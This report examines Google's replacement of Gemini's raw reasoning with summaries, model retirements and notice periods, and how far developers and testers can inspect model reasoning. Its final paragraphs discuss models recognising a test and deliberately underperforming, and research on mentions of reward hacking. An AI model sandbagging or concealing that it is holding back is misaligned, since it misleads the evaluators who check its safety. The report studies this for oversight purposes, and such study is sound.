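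The risk of distillation explains the API's loss of raw thoughts in early 2025 better than it explains the change in AI Studio. Software can collect huge quantities of text from an API, while people mostly use AI Studio by hand. Google also kept showing raw thoughts in AI Studio for months after removing them from the API. Not every company facing the same risk hid its models' reasoning. One protester pointed out that a rival, whose name a moderator had deleted, had just released new models that still returned their full reasoning about 95% of the time.

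Google probably didn't make the change to save money, since it now had to run a second model to write the summaries. It may have wanted AI Studio to match the API. Before May, AI Studio displayed thoughts that the API did not return. Once the API offered summaries, showing the same summaries in AI Studio removed the mismatch. Returning raw thoughts in both places, as the protesters wanted, would also have removed it, and a fear of distillation would explain why Google didn't do that. Preventing distillation is therefore the most likely reason for withholding the text, but Google has not publicly confirmed that this was the deciding reason in May 2025.

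## Was access to the raw thoughts restored?

Google had not restored the raw thoughts to the API by September 2026. In that month's documentation for the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models, Google says it charges for a model's full thoughts "despite only the summary being output from the API".

There is no sign of a restoration or a public trial after that either. Google (2026) announced none in its API changelog up to 13 October, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies the changelog, lists none in its entries from 27 October to 3 December. The changelog is weaker evidence than the documentation, because Google left both 2025 removals out of it and could have run a small private trial without listing it. Kilpatrick has made no known later public statement about bringing back the raw thoughts.

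AI Studio is harder to check, because Google's statement about what it outputs concerns the API. In July 2026 Google added a dashboard to AI Studio that logs developers' calls to its newer API. It also documented paid AI Studio plans with higher quotas and access to premium models, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a third-party log of changes to Google's documentation. Some protesters had suggested offering raw thoughts to a limited group of customers. A paid plan would have been an obvious way to do that, but nothing suggests that Google did.

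The evidence on Gemini 4, which Google first released on 13 October 2026, is also indirect. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) describe how developers can set the amount of thinking, but not what they can read of it. Gemini 4 probably follows the same rule as its predecessors, since Google announced no change.

### What developers received instead

In December 2025 Google launched the Interactions API, which it later made the default way for software to use Gemini. It returns a response as a series of steps in order. If a model planning a trip thinks, calls a weather program and thinks again before answering, the developer receives two thought steps with the call between them. Each thought step contains a signature, which is the encrypted form of the reasoning, and may also contain a summary. Developers can see when the model was thinking, which helps them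 follow an agent's work, but they can't read the raw thoughts.

Google says that even when a developer requests summaries, a thought step may have none if the model thought only briefly or if the thought was an image.

In May 2025, Google Cloud told developers to read the raw thoughts when a prompt didn't work. In August 2026, Google told them to analyse the summaries instead, to see how the model "broke down the task and arrived at its conclusion". That will work when the summary includes the step that went wrong, but in the sales report example, the summary left out the dates that caused the error.

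Developers could also try to avoid hidden reasoning by turning thinking off and asking the model to reason in its visible answer. The production team in the protest thread planned to do this for some tasks. According to Google, developers could reduce thinking on 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens but could not turn it off. They could not turn it off on Gemini 3.1 Pro either. Some smaller Gemini 3 models had a "minimal" setting but might still think a little when using it. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen return an error if a developer requests that setting. Developers can still ask these models to show their working, but the models will do some of it in thoughts that developers pay for and can't read.

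### The retirement of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released the stable version of 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2025, when Doshi said the company planned to support it for a year. It lasted more than 17 months, but Google changed its plans for the model several times.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was first due to shut down on 17 June 2026. A developer whose company used 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash in production asked on a forum which stable model it should move to, since the Gemini 3 alternatives were still previews. Google Cloud later changed the date to 16 October 2026. On 3 August, Tech Dev Notes reported that Google had removed the date from the Gemini API documentation and now listed "no shutdown date announced".

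Google was also turning away some new users before it documented any restriction. In the thread *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, one developer asked Google to add the restriction to its official documentation, because people couldn't tell whether they could use the model. Others asked Google to keep the model. One called it the best, and another valued the 2.5 models because their free tier included search grounding, which lets a model base its answers on search results.

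Google said in a changelog entry dated 18 September that it was limiting the 2.5 models to people who had actively used them, so that it had enough capacity for both old and new applications. It added that the models were "not deprecated" and that it would serve them through the API "until further notice". Tech Dev Notes first recorded the entry on 22 September, so Google may have published it a few days after its stated date.

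On 2 November, 45 days after the date on that entry, Google deprecated 2.5 Pro. According to the changelog entries copied by Releasebot, it removed the model from AI Studio the same day and announced that the API would stop serving it on 1 December. A 1 December entry confirms the change. Requests for 2.5 Pro now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Google charges 3.8 Flash prices for them.

The September notice was of little use for planning because "until further notice" gave developers no minimum period. The restriction on new users was also a warning sign, since Google Cloud's published policy for its own platform is to block new users one month before a stable model retires.

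Redirecting requests keeps only some software working. Releasebot reproduces Google's list of changes that can break a program written for 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3.8 Flash checks thought signatures, uses thinking levels instead of a token budget, and doesn't let the developer write the beginning of the model's reply. It also lacks sampling parameters such as temperature, so a developer can't repeat the test used in the 2025 protest thread to work out which version of 2.5 Pro was answering.

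On Google Cloud, by contrast, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, so the software stops working but the developer learns immediately that the model is gone. Business customers may also have kept 2.5 Pro for longer, since Google Cloud did not mention its retirement in the release notes from August to 23 November.

### Did Google give the notice it promised?

The API product manager had committed Google to giving developers early notice of any switch. Google's changelog shows very uneven practice since then.

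| Model | Type | Announced | Took effect | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Stable | 18 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Preview | 26 February 2026 | 9 March 2026 | 11 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash | Stable | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the API | Stable | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Stable | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 days |

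Google gave much better notice for 2.5 Pro than it had in May 2025, when it redirected requests for the March preview on the day it released the replacement. But the 29 days' notice applied only to the API. Google announced the model's removal from AI Studio on the day it happened, so AI Studio's users seem to have lost the model without warning, as they had the raw thoughts.

Google treated users of Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash worse. It released 3.7 Flash as a stable model on 13 August, with an introductory price meant to last until the end of the year. Eight weeks later it began sending all requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Developers had been able to test 3.8 Flash since early September, but Google didn't announce the switch in the changelog beforehand. It may have warned them by email or on another page. Google Cloud still listed both older models as supported for one of its services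 in mid-November, so its business customers probably had more time.

Hidden thoughts can make a switch between models harder to manage. According to its notice for Gemini 4 Argon, Google will redirect that model's users to Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the same price per token. But Carbon can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks, which Google warned may raise costs and slow responses. A developer whose bill goes up will be able to see how many extra tokens Carbon used, but will probably have only a summary to help explain why.

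### The other undertakings

The product manager had also promised that Google would publish clear guidelines on endpoint stability when the stable models came out. Google did publish such rules, but possibly late. The version in use in mid-2026 dates its naming system to September 2025, three months after the stable release of 2.5 Pro. The rules are also less clear than developers had wanted. Google recommends stable models for most finished software, but says only that they "usually don't change". It promises at least two weeks' notice before deprecating a preview model, but gives no minimum notice for withdrawing a stable one.

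Google does not appear to have followed even its rule for previews. It gave 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, three fewer than the minimum, if the rule already applied in February 2026. Google told developers in a forum post, *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, that on 6 March it would also change its "latest" alias, a name that always leads to the newest version of a model. Google's rules promised two weeks' notice by email before such a change, but in July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes, the company clarified that this covered only breaking changes.

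Kilpatrick's plan to give developers control over summarisation has produced very little. Google documents two values for the Interactions API's `thinking_summaries` setting, "auto" and "none". Developers can turn summaries on or off, as they already could in May 2025, but they can't ask for longer ones or tell the summarising model to keep dates, assumptions or rejected options. They can change how much Gemini thinks, but Google notes that this affects the raw thoughts, not the summaries.

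It is harder to judge whether Google has carried out his intention to "expose more". Summaries can now include images, and the Interactions API shows where each thought came relative to the tool calls. Outsiders can't tell whether the text of the summaries has become more accurate or detailed, because they have no raw thoughts to compare it with.

Kilpatrick had also predicted that developers would need raw thoughts to trace what agents do. Google has since built several tracing tools, but they record an agent's actions, not its reasoning. Google Cloud introduced one in September 2026 that shows how an agent's requests travel between services and tools. Another, released in October, records the model, token counts, response time and error code for each request, but not the prompt or response. These tools can show a developer which call failed or took too long. If a call worked but the model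 had chosen the wrong dates for it, the developer would still have to infer why.

### What other companies' models show

Developers would probably not have regained access to the full reasoning by switching to OpenAI or Anthropic, since both were also hiding reasoning in 2025 and OpenAI was still defending the practice in November 2026.

Developers can download open-weight models, run them on their own computers and keep everything the models write, including any reasoning before the answer. Young's study of faithfulness depended on this kind of access. In April 2026, Google released two versions of Gemma 4, its open-weight family, with about 26 billion and 31 billion parameters. Google can't replace the thoughts of a downloaded Gemma model with summaries, because the text never passes through its servers.

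This would have suited the protester who wanted Google to refuse plainly so they could run a model locally. It is less useful to a developer who needs Gemini, because another model's thoughts don't show why Gemini misread a prompt. Running an open-weight model through a hosting service, such as Google Cloud, which hosts recent DeepSeek models, also weakens the guarantee, since the service controls what it returns.

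### Selected customers and outside testers

Google gives some approved customers special access to Gemini 4, but nothing suggests this includes the raw thoughts. Under its Fairwind Program, organisations doing defensive cybersecurity work can apply to use separate "cyber" versions of the models. Google Cloud lists the same thinking levels for the cyber version of Gemini 4 Neon as for the ordinary one and does not mention raw thoughts. The program still shows that Google can vet customers and give them models it withholds from the public.

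The safety report on Gemini 4 Argon also has sections on independent external testing for misuse in cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether Google lets these testers read the raw thoughts. They could learn much of what they need from the model's answers alone, for instance by checking whether it gives dangerous instructions or breaks into a test network.

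Answers are less informative when testers want to know whether a model has recognised a test and is deliberately doing badly. Google devotes a section of the report to this problem. A model that held back might give the same wrong answer as one that didn't know the right one. Its thoughts could reveal the difference, although models sometimes leave out signs that they are holding back. Google's researchers can look for these signs, as they did when they studied how training affected the model's mentions of reward hacking. A tester who received only summaries would depend on Google's summarising model to include them.
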